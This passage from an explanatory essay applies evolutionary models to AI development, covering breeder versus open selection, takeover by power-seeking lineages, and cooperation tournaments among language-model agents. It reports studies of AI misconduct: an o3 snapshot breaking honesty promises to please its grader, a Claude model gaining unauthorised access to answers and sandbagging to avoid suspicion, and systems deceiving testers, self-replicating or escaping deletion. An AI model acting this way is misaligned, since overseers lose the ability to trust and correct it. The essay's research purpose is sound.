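Here it is cheapest to generate five variants. The best number rises to nine if a single variant can close almost the entire gap, and falls to three if it can close at most a fifth. On very hard problems, where a variant can close no more than 0.5% of the gap, it is cheapest not to search at all. Agents that learn faster also need fewer variants. If computing became cheaper, each lineage would have reason to generate more variation internally, regardless of the number of lineages.

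These figures assume that every variant is an improvement, that the agent's abilities stay constant, and that the evaluator is right. Lo and Zhao drop the third assumption. If the evaluator favours the wrong behaviour, the agent's lineage converges on that behaviour just as quickly, and extra variants speed up the convergence. The lineage that already had the right behaviour can eventually replace the agent's lineage, but slowly if the evaluator is only slightly wrong. If the evaluator favours 55:45 when 60:40 is best, the correct lineage grows only about 0.5% faster per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, it would need about 1,800 generations to reach half the population.

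Diversity and selection together protect the population in this model, since it recovers only because one lineage did not follow the flawed evaluator. However, "correct" here means whatever the environment rewards. If the environment rewarded power-seeking and the evaluator penalised it, the same process would slowly reverse the evaluator's effect.

### How far AI already designs AI

People still do much of the design work that Harris's model assigns to AI. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

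The estimate uses a scale of automation from the nonprofit Epoch AI, on which an AI "leads" a task when it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. A bias shared by Claude models could affect the ratings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan for outside evaluators to monitor these figures.

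Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that an AI that leads makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. As AIs make more of these decisions, people lose influence over which designs get proposed, and their main remaining control is allocating computing power, as in Harris's model. Anthropic has started to publish how it divides its computing power, which it considers one of the easiest inputs to verify.

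AI assistance also seems to be speeding up development. The evaluation organisation METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. If faster improvement also means replacing models more often, selection will have more generations per year in which to act.

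## Whether developers breed AI systems or lose control of their selection

In Harris's model, AI programs propose new designs and people decide only how much computing power each lineage receives. Farmers are in a similar position, since they cannot write a calf's genes but can choose which bulls to breed. In breeder selection, people decide which systems to copy and by what criteria, so they can favour docility if they want it. In open selection, nobody controls the copying, and selection favours whatever traits lead to the most copies in the systems' surroundings.

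Since 2025, philosophers and biologists have argued over whether developers breed AI systems or lose control of their selection. They also disagree about whether breeding would keep power-seeking down even where developers stay in control.

### The case that AI is domesticated

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but think these are very easy to meet. They use a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who placed evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with dimensions such as how closely offspring resemble their parents and how far success depends on an individual's own traits instead of luck. A population that scores highly on every dimension is a textbook case of natural selection. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves but never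 vary.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is far from the textbook case of natural selection too. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so new variants may come mostly from engineers, who have some idea of what a change will do. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once, whereas biological populations mostly change in small steps. Companies borrow from their rivals, which mixes the lines of descent. Most importantly, people choose which systems to keep, and Boudry and Friederich consider foresight in selection more important than foresight in design.

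Directed design and large leaps belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, and they could outweigh selection if developers used them to reduce power-seeking. Borrowing between lineages is less reassuring because it can also spread harmful traits. Bacteria often acquire antibiotic resistance by taking up genes from other bacteria, which makes resistance spread faster. Similarly, if loose rules make one company's sales agent more profitable, rivals can copy those rules without copying the agent.

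The argument about foresight relies on an analogy with domestication, which biologists usually define as human control of reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Dogs are a clearer example, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Selection produced the opposite of selfishness in these dogs, even though variation, heredity and differences in fitness were all present.

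Hendrycks set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little importance in biological theory. Boudry and Friederich reply that it is crucial for forecasting which traits will spread. They are right, because Lewontin's conditions don't determine whether power-seeking covaries positively or negatively with fitness, and a breeder can influence which it is. But Boudry and Friederich also point out that domesticated animals need not be safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed lethal AI systems while fully controlling which ones it copied.

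Market competition complicates the breeding analogy, because no single breeder is in charge. Boudry and Friederich respond that competing airlines became steadily safer because passengers wanted safety and failures were expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed lapses in security and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But an air disaster is public, and the airline's customers are among the dead. An AI agent that breaks rules unnoticed benefits its customer and harms somebody else, so its maker may never face a comparable penalty.

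The two philosophers do accept Hendrycks's conclusion in one situation, where AI systems copy themselves without supervision and compete for money and computing time. Such systems would have "gone feral", like domesticated animals that escape human control. Many generations of this competition could produce systems that seek dominance and resist shutdown. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, domestication can leave a species poorly suited to life in the wild, but some domesticated species establish themselves there anyway.

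### Why breeding for intelligence may differ from breeding for milk

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, find the comparison with farm animals too reassuring. The abstract of their paper *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, their term for open selection. Tierra, a sealed digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an example of an ecosystem. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of those parasites, although nobody had selected for either.

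Farmers bred cattle for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helped the animals escape. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability, and people control animals through superior cognition. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release for the paper, the team predicts that this kind of breeding will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control.

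Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have improved for decades, far beyond the best human players, without becoming any harder to control. Boudry argues that a drive to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess programs are a weak test of this because they can only choose moves. A drive may need thousands of generations to evolve from nothing, but Boudry also says that language models produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing. If so, the behaviour already exists, and selection only has to make it more common, which can take a few dozen generations.

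Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warn that any imperfect control selects for systems that can get around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that 90% of systems are honest, 9% deceive clumsily and 1% deceive skilfully, and that developers' tests remove 90% of the clumsy deceivers but only 10% of the skilful ones. After one round, deceivers fall from 10% of the population to about 2%, but half of them are now skilful. After two rounds, deceivers make up about 1% of the population, and 90% of them are skilful.

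Testing has still made deception much rarer in this example. Because the tests remove a tenth of skilful deceivers each generation, these systems become more common relative to honest ones only if deception helps them spread more than 11% faster per generation. With a 20% advantage, they would outnumber honest systems after 59 generations. Whether imperfect control eventually fails therefore depends on how much deception helps systems spread compared with how often tests catch it.

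The April paper also objects that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Anyone can copy and modify a downloadable model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, but a platform may later select for engagement, or an attacker for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, as when medieval farmers developed their crops without a central plan. He adds that varied selection criteria make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one type, such as a dominance-seeking one.

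This argument supports diversity among the selectors, but simple arithmetic backs only part of it. Suppose half of all customers favour constrained agents with a power-seeking score of 0.1, and the other half favour, equally strongly, aggressive agents with a score of 0.9. If each market starts with equal numbers of both types, average power-seeking stays at 0.5 however long selection continues. But the two markets diverge until one contains only constrained agents and the other only aggressive ones, as dog breeding produced both poodles and fighting dogs. That may be tolerable if the aggressive agents harm only the people who chose them, but this is unlikely if they compete for resources or break into computers.

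Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Central control would stop customers from breeding aggressive lineages, but it could also remove much of the benefit of hedging across diverse lineages. If one authority approved every copy using the same tests, a flaw those tests missed could reach every system.

Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but thinks it plausible that some will eventually escape anyway. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which people use domesticated AI to hunt feral AI. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a population of agents that nobody could remove would be under open selection, whether or not it threatened human survival.

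### Selecting by test results

PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's case, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered it in July in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. Developers have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests are poor at finding rare failures. For example, a system that fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of passing all of 10,000 tests. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times daily.

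Müller and colleagues add that deception gives AI systems leverage over people. It could help the systems gain the ability to copy themselves with heritable variations, which could lead to open selection. They also cite tests in which existing systems copied themselves, but acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. They argue that because so much is at stake, uncertainty is no reason to postpone regulation.

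Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that such precaution ignores the harm of doing without a technology. Fear of nuclear power, for instance, prolonged the use of fossil fuels and caused tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. On testing, he points out that breeders judged dogs by appearance and behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. This shows that breeding by outward traits can work, but an AI system, unlike a dog, might work out what its developers are testing for.

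Selection by outward signs can also go wrong without deliberate deception. Soubki and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment on widowbirds in which researchers glued extra feathers to the tails of some males. Those males mated more successfully, although the researchers found no sign that tail length affected how well males held their territories. The females responded to a feature that the researchers could alter without changing anything else about the bird.

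Boudry has a more basic objection to calling AI deceptive. A deceptive animal leaves more offspring because it fools others, but he argues that nothing about a deployed language model's future depends on whether it fools anyone, so what looks like deception is only an imitation of human text. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. If visible deception can prevent a model's release, a model that hides its deception has an advantage over one that shows it, whether or not either model has intentions.

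If a company cancelled a release because the model had deceived its testers and strayed outside its authorised tasks, the company would be acting as a breeder and selecting against traits close to power-seeking. The lineage could still continue, because developers could train a successor from the same weights or on the same data. The effect on selection would depend on how much of the rejected model's behaviour the successor inherited. The company might also have released a model with the same faults if it had behaved well during testing.

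Companies may have commercial reasons to select against such behaviour. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that pressure to release new models also gives companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Models have scored better over time on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This counts against Hendrycks's premise that competition will push developers to cut back oversight, but the scores measure only how models behave during testing.

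### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

A model may behave well in tests because it does what its developers want, or because it does whatever it expects to be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its expectations about the grader guide its behaviour.

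Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A model might notice that it could cheat on a programming task, reason that a grader would probably catch the cheating, and solve the task properly. It would be reward-seeking but not reward hacking, and a breeder who saw only its answers would have no reason to reject it.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for reward-seeking by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They did this through further training on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. They kept the information out of the prompt because a capable model might recognise it as a test. The basic procedure has three steps:

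1. One copy of the model trains on documents describing a grader that rewards a certain coding style and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite style.
2. Another copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks. If each copy tends to use the style that its own documents attribute to the grader, the model is siding with the grader.

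The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents had to set two parties against each other. In preliminary experiments with documents about only one party, models guessed from that party's preference what others would want, so the results did not reveal whom a model was trying to please. To check the final method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three.

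They then applied it to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while their preferences among other parties changed little. In a more serious test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

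| Snapshot of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards completing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late snapshot mostly did what the grader rewarded, against the company's wishes. When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, the snapshot kept its promises 87% of the time. That was close to its rate before the extra training, so the documents had not taught it to break promises.

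OpenAI controlled the tasks and rewards in this run, yet training strengthened a tendency the company did not intend. Charles Darwin saw the same problem in the breeding of farm animals. In a passage that Soubki and colleagues quote, he warned that anyone who breeds for one peculiarity will "almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure".

Retraining may not fix the problem. Højmark and colleagues argue that if developers penalise a reward-seeking model for bad behaviour, it may learn only what graders reward in that situation. They also cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

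Reward-seeking differs from power-seeking, and a model that works for high scores may do no harm while its graders are good. Højmark and colleagues worry more about situations where graders are missing or flawed, or where a model could take over the scoring process. Their experiments covered only coding environments, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published snapshots from before and after comparable training. Such training evidently does not always produce measurable reward-seeking. The model, the tasks or the amount of training could explain the difference.

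Developers can also examine a model's internal activity, although Müller and colleagues assume they can only observe its behaviour. Anthropic has used a monitor that reads this activity during training. According to Højmark and colleagues, the monitor found signs of attention to graders in about 5% of sampled episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Such tools let developers select on some of the internal processes behind behaviour, but the original problem would return if a model learned to satisfy the monitor.

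### How varied training may favour reward-seeking

The variety of training tasks may affect how strongly training favours reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

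A formula in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) suggests how that could happen. In a common form of reinforcement learning, each batch of answers strengthens a behaviour in proportion to both the fraction of answers that contain it and how far those answers score above the average for the same prompt. Suppose a trick useful for only one task appears in 20% of the answers to that task, while reasoning about the grader appears in 1% of the answers to every task and raises scores by as much as the trick does.

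If training consists of that one task, the trick initially gets 20 times as much reinforcement as reasoning about the grader. If training covers 100 tasks equally, the trick appears in only 0.2% of all answers, so reasoning about the grader gets five times as much reinforcement as the trick. The two get equal reinforcement at 20 tasks, or at 200 if reasoning about the grader starts out ten times rarer. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can likewise start out rarer and still dominate if training is varied enough.

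Training tasks can vary widely within a single lineage, but this variety could reduce the hedging benefit of using many lineages. Makers of general-purpose agents have good reason to train them on a wide range of tasks. If they all do so, separate lineages may become reward-seeking without any copying between them.

The same mathematics could make developers better at breeding AI systems. *Beam Model Technical Report* forecast the effects of reinforcement learning from how common a behaviour was before training and how much the reward favoured it. It compared predicted with actual gains across 318 training runs and found that using both quantities made the forecasts more accurate. A developer who can predict that a reward will spread an unwanted trait can change the reward before training starts.

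### Signs of a shift to open selection

The line between breeding and open selection will be hard to use in regulation unless someone can measure it, as Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out. They propose that assessors check the whole system around a model for five properties:

- It can replicate or start new instances on its own.
- Its prompts, memories, code or other components persist and pass to later versions.
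- Some process changes those components, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- Rewards, sales, user engagement or success at evading controls favour some variants over others.
- It can act on the outside world, for instance through browsers, cloud computing or robots.

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and merged models. Before release, developers would have to show that an agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and that it passed shutdown tests specified in advance. They call these conditions thresholds but give no numerical limits. A closely supervised breeding programme could also have most of the five properties. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrite their own code, but Boudry notes that people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which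 agents produce successors.

Selection is open when human decisions no longer determine which systems spread. A widening gap between how models behave in tests and how they behave in use would be an early warning, but it would not by itself show that this had happened. Developers would still be choosing which systems to copy, though badly.

A failed attempt to retire an agent would be much stronger evidence that a developer has lost control than a large number of copies starting automatically. Companies routinely let software launch thousands of agents and can stop them all at once. When a developer retires an agent that it runs on its own computers, the number of active copies should fall to zero. If copies keep running on computing power that nobody assigned to them, or reappear after deletion, the developer has lost control of that lineage.

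Another sign that developers were losing control of selection would be agents that pay for their own computing power with money they earn or steal, since these agents would no longer depend on people to select them. How fast they multiplied relative to supervised agents would matter more than how many there were at first, although even a shrinking population might do damage.

Records of descent could reveal a less obvious shift away from breeder selection. Under breeder selection, a lineage's growth should depend on the choices of the people who test, buy and copy it, and should change when their criteria do. Suppose developers and customers start to reject agents that evade filters or resist deletion. If the lineages best at evasion still grow fastest, the covariance between evasion and fitness has stayed positive despite their efforts to select against it.

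## How one power-seeking lineage could take over a constrained population

A lineage that escapes its developer's control, or that a careless developer releases, will usually start as a tiny part of the population. Whether it grows depends first on its invasion fitness, which is how much faster it spreads than the established lineages while it is still too rare to affect them. The newcomer tends to grow if its invasion fitness is positive and die out if it is negative. In most of the models below, unlike in Harris's, a program's fitness depends on which other programs are running, so the same aggressive lineage may fail in one population, take over another, and spread only partway in a third.

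### Luck in small populations

The Moran process models how a newcomer's lineage spreads or dies out in a population of fixed size. At each step, it copies one system, favouring fitter ones, and deletes one at random. Suppose one aggressive system is 10% fitter than the 19 constrained systems around it. Whenever the number of aggressive systems changes, it is 1.1 times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. The aggressive lineage is like a gambler who starts with one coin, has slightly favourable odds on every bet, and plays until going broke or holding all 20 coins.

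The chance of ending up with everything is the fixation probability. If r is the newcomer's fitness relative to its rivals and N is the size of the population, the solution to the gambler's problem is

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

For r = 1.1 and N = 20, this gives 10.7%. A newcomer with no advantage would take over 5% of the time, since each of the 20 systems is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole later population. A 10% advantage roughly doubles the newcomer's chances, but its lineage still dies out almost nine times in ten.

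The danger comes from repeated attempts. If ten such systems arrive independently, each after the last has died out, the chance that at least one takes over is 1 − 0.893¹⁰, or about 68%. More developers and experiments produce more new lineages, and if one in 20 is aggressive, 200 new lineages will include about ten aggressive ones.

Luck matters less in large populations. Among 1,000 systems, the newcomer with a 10% advantage still takes over about 9% of the time, but one with no advantage does so only 0.1% of the time. A newcomer that is 10% less fit than its rivals has a 1.5% chance among 20 systems and practically none among 1,000. The odds therefore depend on what counts as an individual. A market may contain millions of running agents, but if 20 large customers each choose one model for all their agents, it behaves more like a population of 20, and an aggressive lineage could take over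 even though selection was against it.

### When aggression limits itself

The Moran example assumes that the aggressive lineage keeps its advantage however common it becomes. Aggression often becomes less advantageous as it spreads, because aggressors meet each other more often. The biologist John Maynard Smith described this with the Hawk-Dove game, which grew out of his work with George Price.

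Two animals meet over a prize worth 2. Two Doves share it and get 1 each. A Hawk takes the whole prize from a Dove, which retreats with nothing. Two Hawks fight, and the loser suffers an injury that costs 4, so each Hawk gets (2 − 4)/2, or −1, on average. If Hawks make up a share p of the population, the average payoffs are:

- Hawk: 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p
- Dove: 1 − p

A lone Hawk earns about 2 among Doves that earn 1, so Hawks can invade. The two payoffs are equal when Hawks make up half the population, and Doves do better above that point, so Hawks stop spreading there. The covariance between aggression and fitness is then zero, even though the population is as varied as it can be, and the average payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

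In general, the Hawks' share of the population levels off at the value of the prize divided by the harm from losing a fight. If that harm were 2.5 instead of 4, Hawks would reach 80%, and if it were less than the value of the prize, they would take over completely. The harm limits aggression only if it falls on the aggressors. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI companies' web crawlers that competed to download training data and knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. Much of the harm fell on the sites, so it gave the crawlers' operators little reason to hold back.

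### When the majority can police an invader

A constrained majority need not wait for aggressors to hurt each other. It can refuse to deal with them, report them or block their access. Suppose that aggression adds 0.2 to a lineage's growth per generation, and that punishment subtracts 0.3 times the constrained share of the population, because only constrained systems punish. If aggressors make up a share x, their net advantage is

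0.2 − 0.3(1 − x)

A rare invader has an advantage of −0.1, so it dies out. The advantage reaches zero when the invader's share of the population, x, is one third. Above that share, too few punishers remain to stop the invader, and its advantage increases as it spreads.

Policing of this kind stops small invasions but not large ones. If a provider with 40% of the market released an update that made its agents aggressive, the invasion would start above the threshold, so the number of providers matters a great deal. The table assumes that providers have equal market shares and that each has an independent 5% chance of turning aggressive.

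| Providers | Number that must turn aggressive to exceed one third | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 9.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.1% |

Two providers are less safe than one, but ten are much safer than either. Here diversity protects against takeover as well as joint failure. The benefit shrinks if providers share training data or methods that could make several of them aggressive at once.

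The threshold disappears if punishment is too weak. If the majority notices only half of all violations, the expected punishment for a rare invader falls to 0.15, below the advantage of 0.2, so even a lone invader will grow. The majority has to catch more than two-thirds of violations to keep it out. The threshold also falls as aggression becomes more profitable, from a third of the population at an advantage of 0.2 to a tenth at 0.27.

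The majority also needs a reason to punish. If punishing sets back the system that does it, well-behaved systems that leave it to others will do better than those that punish, and may replace them. Reputation can remove this problem. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes eight types of social norm that can keep cooperation stable. Under each, someone with a good reputation can punish someone with a bad one by refusing to help them, and still keep the good reputation.

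*Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) tests one of these norms against 15 rival strategies. A population that follows the norm keeps out all 15 in every prisoner's dilemma and every snowdrift game (another name for Hawk-Dove). Reputation could therefore exclude Hawks that would otherwise make up half the population. But some of the rival strategies can invade in the stag hunt, where cooperating with a cooperator yields more than exploiting one.

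Language-model agents may be willing to do this policing. In the experiments in *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents Under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents punished unfairness towards others, though their behaviour depended on the cost of enforcement. A diverse majority should notice more kinds of violation than copies of a single model, which share blind spots. But its members must agree on what counts as a violation, share their records, and recognise an offender that returns under a new name. Otherwise the punishment term is close to zero, however large the majority is.

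### Tournaments with repeated matches

Researchers have run evolutionary tournaments between language-model agents, mostly using the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting always earns more points in a single round, but a defector who expects to meet the same partner again may lose more from retaliation than it gains.

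Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven such tournaments. Most had 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, one OpenAI model and one Google Gemini model. Every agent played every other, and the researchers then adjusted the number of copies according to the square of each type's relative score. They repeated this over five phases, varying the chance that a match ended after each round. The results for the more advanced models were:

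| Chance of ending after each round | Copies of GPT-4o mini | Copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 85% |
| 25% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 77% |
| 75% | 2 → 0 | 2 → 16 | 2% |

A simple calculation predicts this switch. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, a player earns 3 points in every round by cooperating, or 5 points once and 1 point in each later round by defecting. Cooperating earns more on average if the chance of another round is above 50%. That chance was 90% and 75% in the two peaceful tournaments, but 25% in the one that Gemini won. GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time in that tournament and had died out by the third phase.

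Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, and squaring the scores amplified small differences. In the harshest tournament, Gemini averaged 2.21 points per move and GPT-4o mini averaged 2.17, yet Gemini ended with two-thirds of the population. Gemini cooperated in long matches and exploited its partners in short ones, so the winning trait was not constant aggression, and anyone who had observed Gemini only in long matches would have underestimated the risk.

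In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write complete strategies in advance instead of choosing each move. In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar applied their method to four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, then turned them into code. The strategies played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. A Moran process with 12 agents then ran 500 times per condition, each time until only one attitude remained.

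When the population started with four agents of each attitude, cooperation won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Neutral strategies, which also cooperated most of the time, narrowly led in the other two. Aggression took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the combination, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Even when eight of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, in every combination aggression won less often than the 67% expected by chance.

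These populations started with several aggressive agents, so they were not a direct test of invasion by one. But the payoffs that Zúñiga Bolívar reports imply that a lone aggressive agent among 11 cooperative agents from the same model would earn between 38% and 95% as much as its rivals, depending on the model and prompt. Its invasion fitness would be negative in all 12 combinations of model and prompt.

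The same payoffs create a threshold like the one in the punishment model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the prompt that disguised the game as a real-world scenario, its aggressive strategies earned 1.29 points per round against each other, while its cooperative strategies earned 0.99 against them. Leaving neutral strategies aside, aggressive strategies would start to spread once they exceeded about 72% of the population. Aggression won 65% of the runs that began just below that level, at 67%.

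Mistakes made policing harder. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite, aggressive takeovers became more common in all 12 balanced populations, reaching 40% in one. Strategies that retaliate can fall into long feuds after an accidental defection. When aggressive strategies started in the majority, they took over in 52% to 77% of the runs with mistakes.

Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with four Chinese models in *Not a Monolith* (2026), using a single outside model to turn all strategies into code. Aggression was again never the most common winner in a balanced population without mistakes. With the plainest prompt, it won between 1% of runs (Qwen3-Max) and 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro). The average was 5% for both the Chinese and the Western models, so a model's country of origin would have been little help in predicting how easily aggression could spread among its strategies.

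### Large groups and imitation

In the tournaments described so far, agents played in pairs, so each knew who had defected and could respond. In 2026, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played in anonymous groups of 4 or 64. After each round, an assistant learned only how many of the others had cooperated, so it couldn't tell which ones had defected.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for each of three games. In the public goods game, the rules double every contribution and share the result equally. In the collective risk game, at least half the group must contribute to avert a disaster. In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that can collapse. Each generation had three steps:

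1. Every user's assistant plays in at least four groups, for 20 rounds each.
2. Each user looks at one random peer's earnings and may copy that peer's choice of model and attitude. The chance of copying is 50% if they earned the same, and at most 73% if the peer earned more.
3. A few users switch model or attitude at random.

The researchers ran this 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations in each run. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

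| Game | Selfish share, groups of 4 | Selfish share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 89% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 82% | 91% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 44% | 81% | 91% | 15% |

The competition started with six combinations of model and attitude. In groups of 64, one of them, the selfish version of GPT-5.4 Mini, ended up with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game.

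Within any public goods group, selfish users do better than collective ones, because a contributor gets back only 50% of its contribution in a group of four and 3% in a group of 64. Small groups help cooperation because their makeup varies. If half of all users are collective, a collective user in a group of four has a one in eight chance of meeting only other collective users, and such groups earn far more than selfish ones. In a group of 64 this practically never happens. Every group's makeup is close to the population average, so collective users cannot benefit from being grouped together.

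However, a selfish instruction does not always lead to a destructive outcome. When the researchers made users more responsive to differences in earnings, selfish Gemini strategies grew to 87% of the population in the common resource game with groups of four. Welfare was still 94%, because these strategies managed the resource well.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found what looks like the opposite effect of size. They had five commercial models play a collective risk game in groups of six. Each player started with 40 units and could contribute up to 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 in total, each player risked losing the units it had kept. They then used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread through imitation.

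In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which typically contributed 2 units per round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. In a population of 30, it favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed its exact share, as long as the risk of disaster was 50% or more. The switch came at a population of seven or eight.

Suppose, for example, that five players contribute 20 units each and Qwen contributes 18, so the group misses its target by 2. With a 90% risk of disaster, Qwen can expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2. If Qwen had also contributed 20, everyone would have kept 20. Qwen is much worse off than it could have been, but it still has 10% more than anyone else in the group. Its lineage therefore spreads if this group is the entire population, but falls behind if there are other groups in which everyone keeps 20.

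The two results are compatible because Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups within a fixed population, while Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population but kept group size fixed. In both cases, destructive behaviour did best where groups could not outcompete each other. For AI, this suggests that aggression is more dangerous when all lineages depend on one shared resource, such as a power grid or public trust. A lineage that damages that resource harms its competitors as much as itself, so it is at no competitive disadvantage.

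Cooperation also depends on who interacts with whom. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with their neighbours on a network while their prompts evolved. Cooperation lasted for all 100 generations, but its stability depended heavily on the shape of the network.

### What agents can see and agree on

If anonymity helps selfish lineages, complete transparency might stop them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, using agents that submitted programs instead of moves. Each program could read its opponent's code before acting. All the agents used the Kimi K2 model, but a third were told to maximise their payoff, a third to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third to deceive where it helped.

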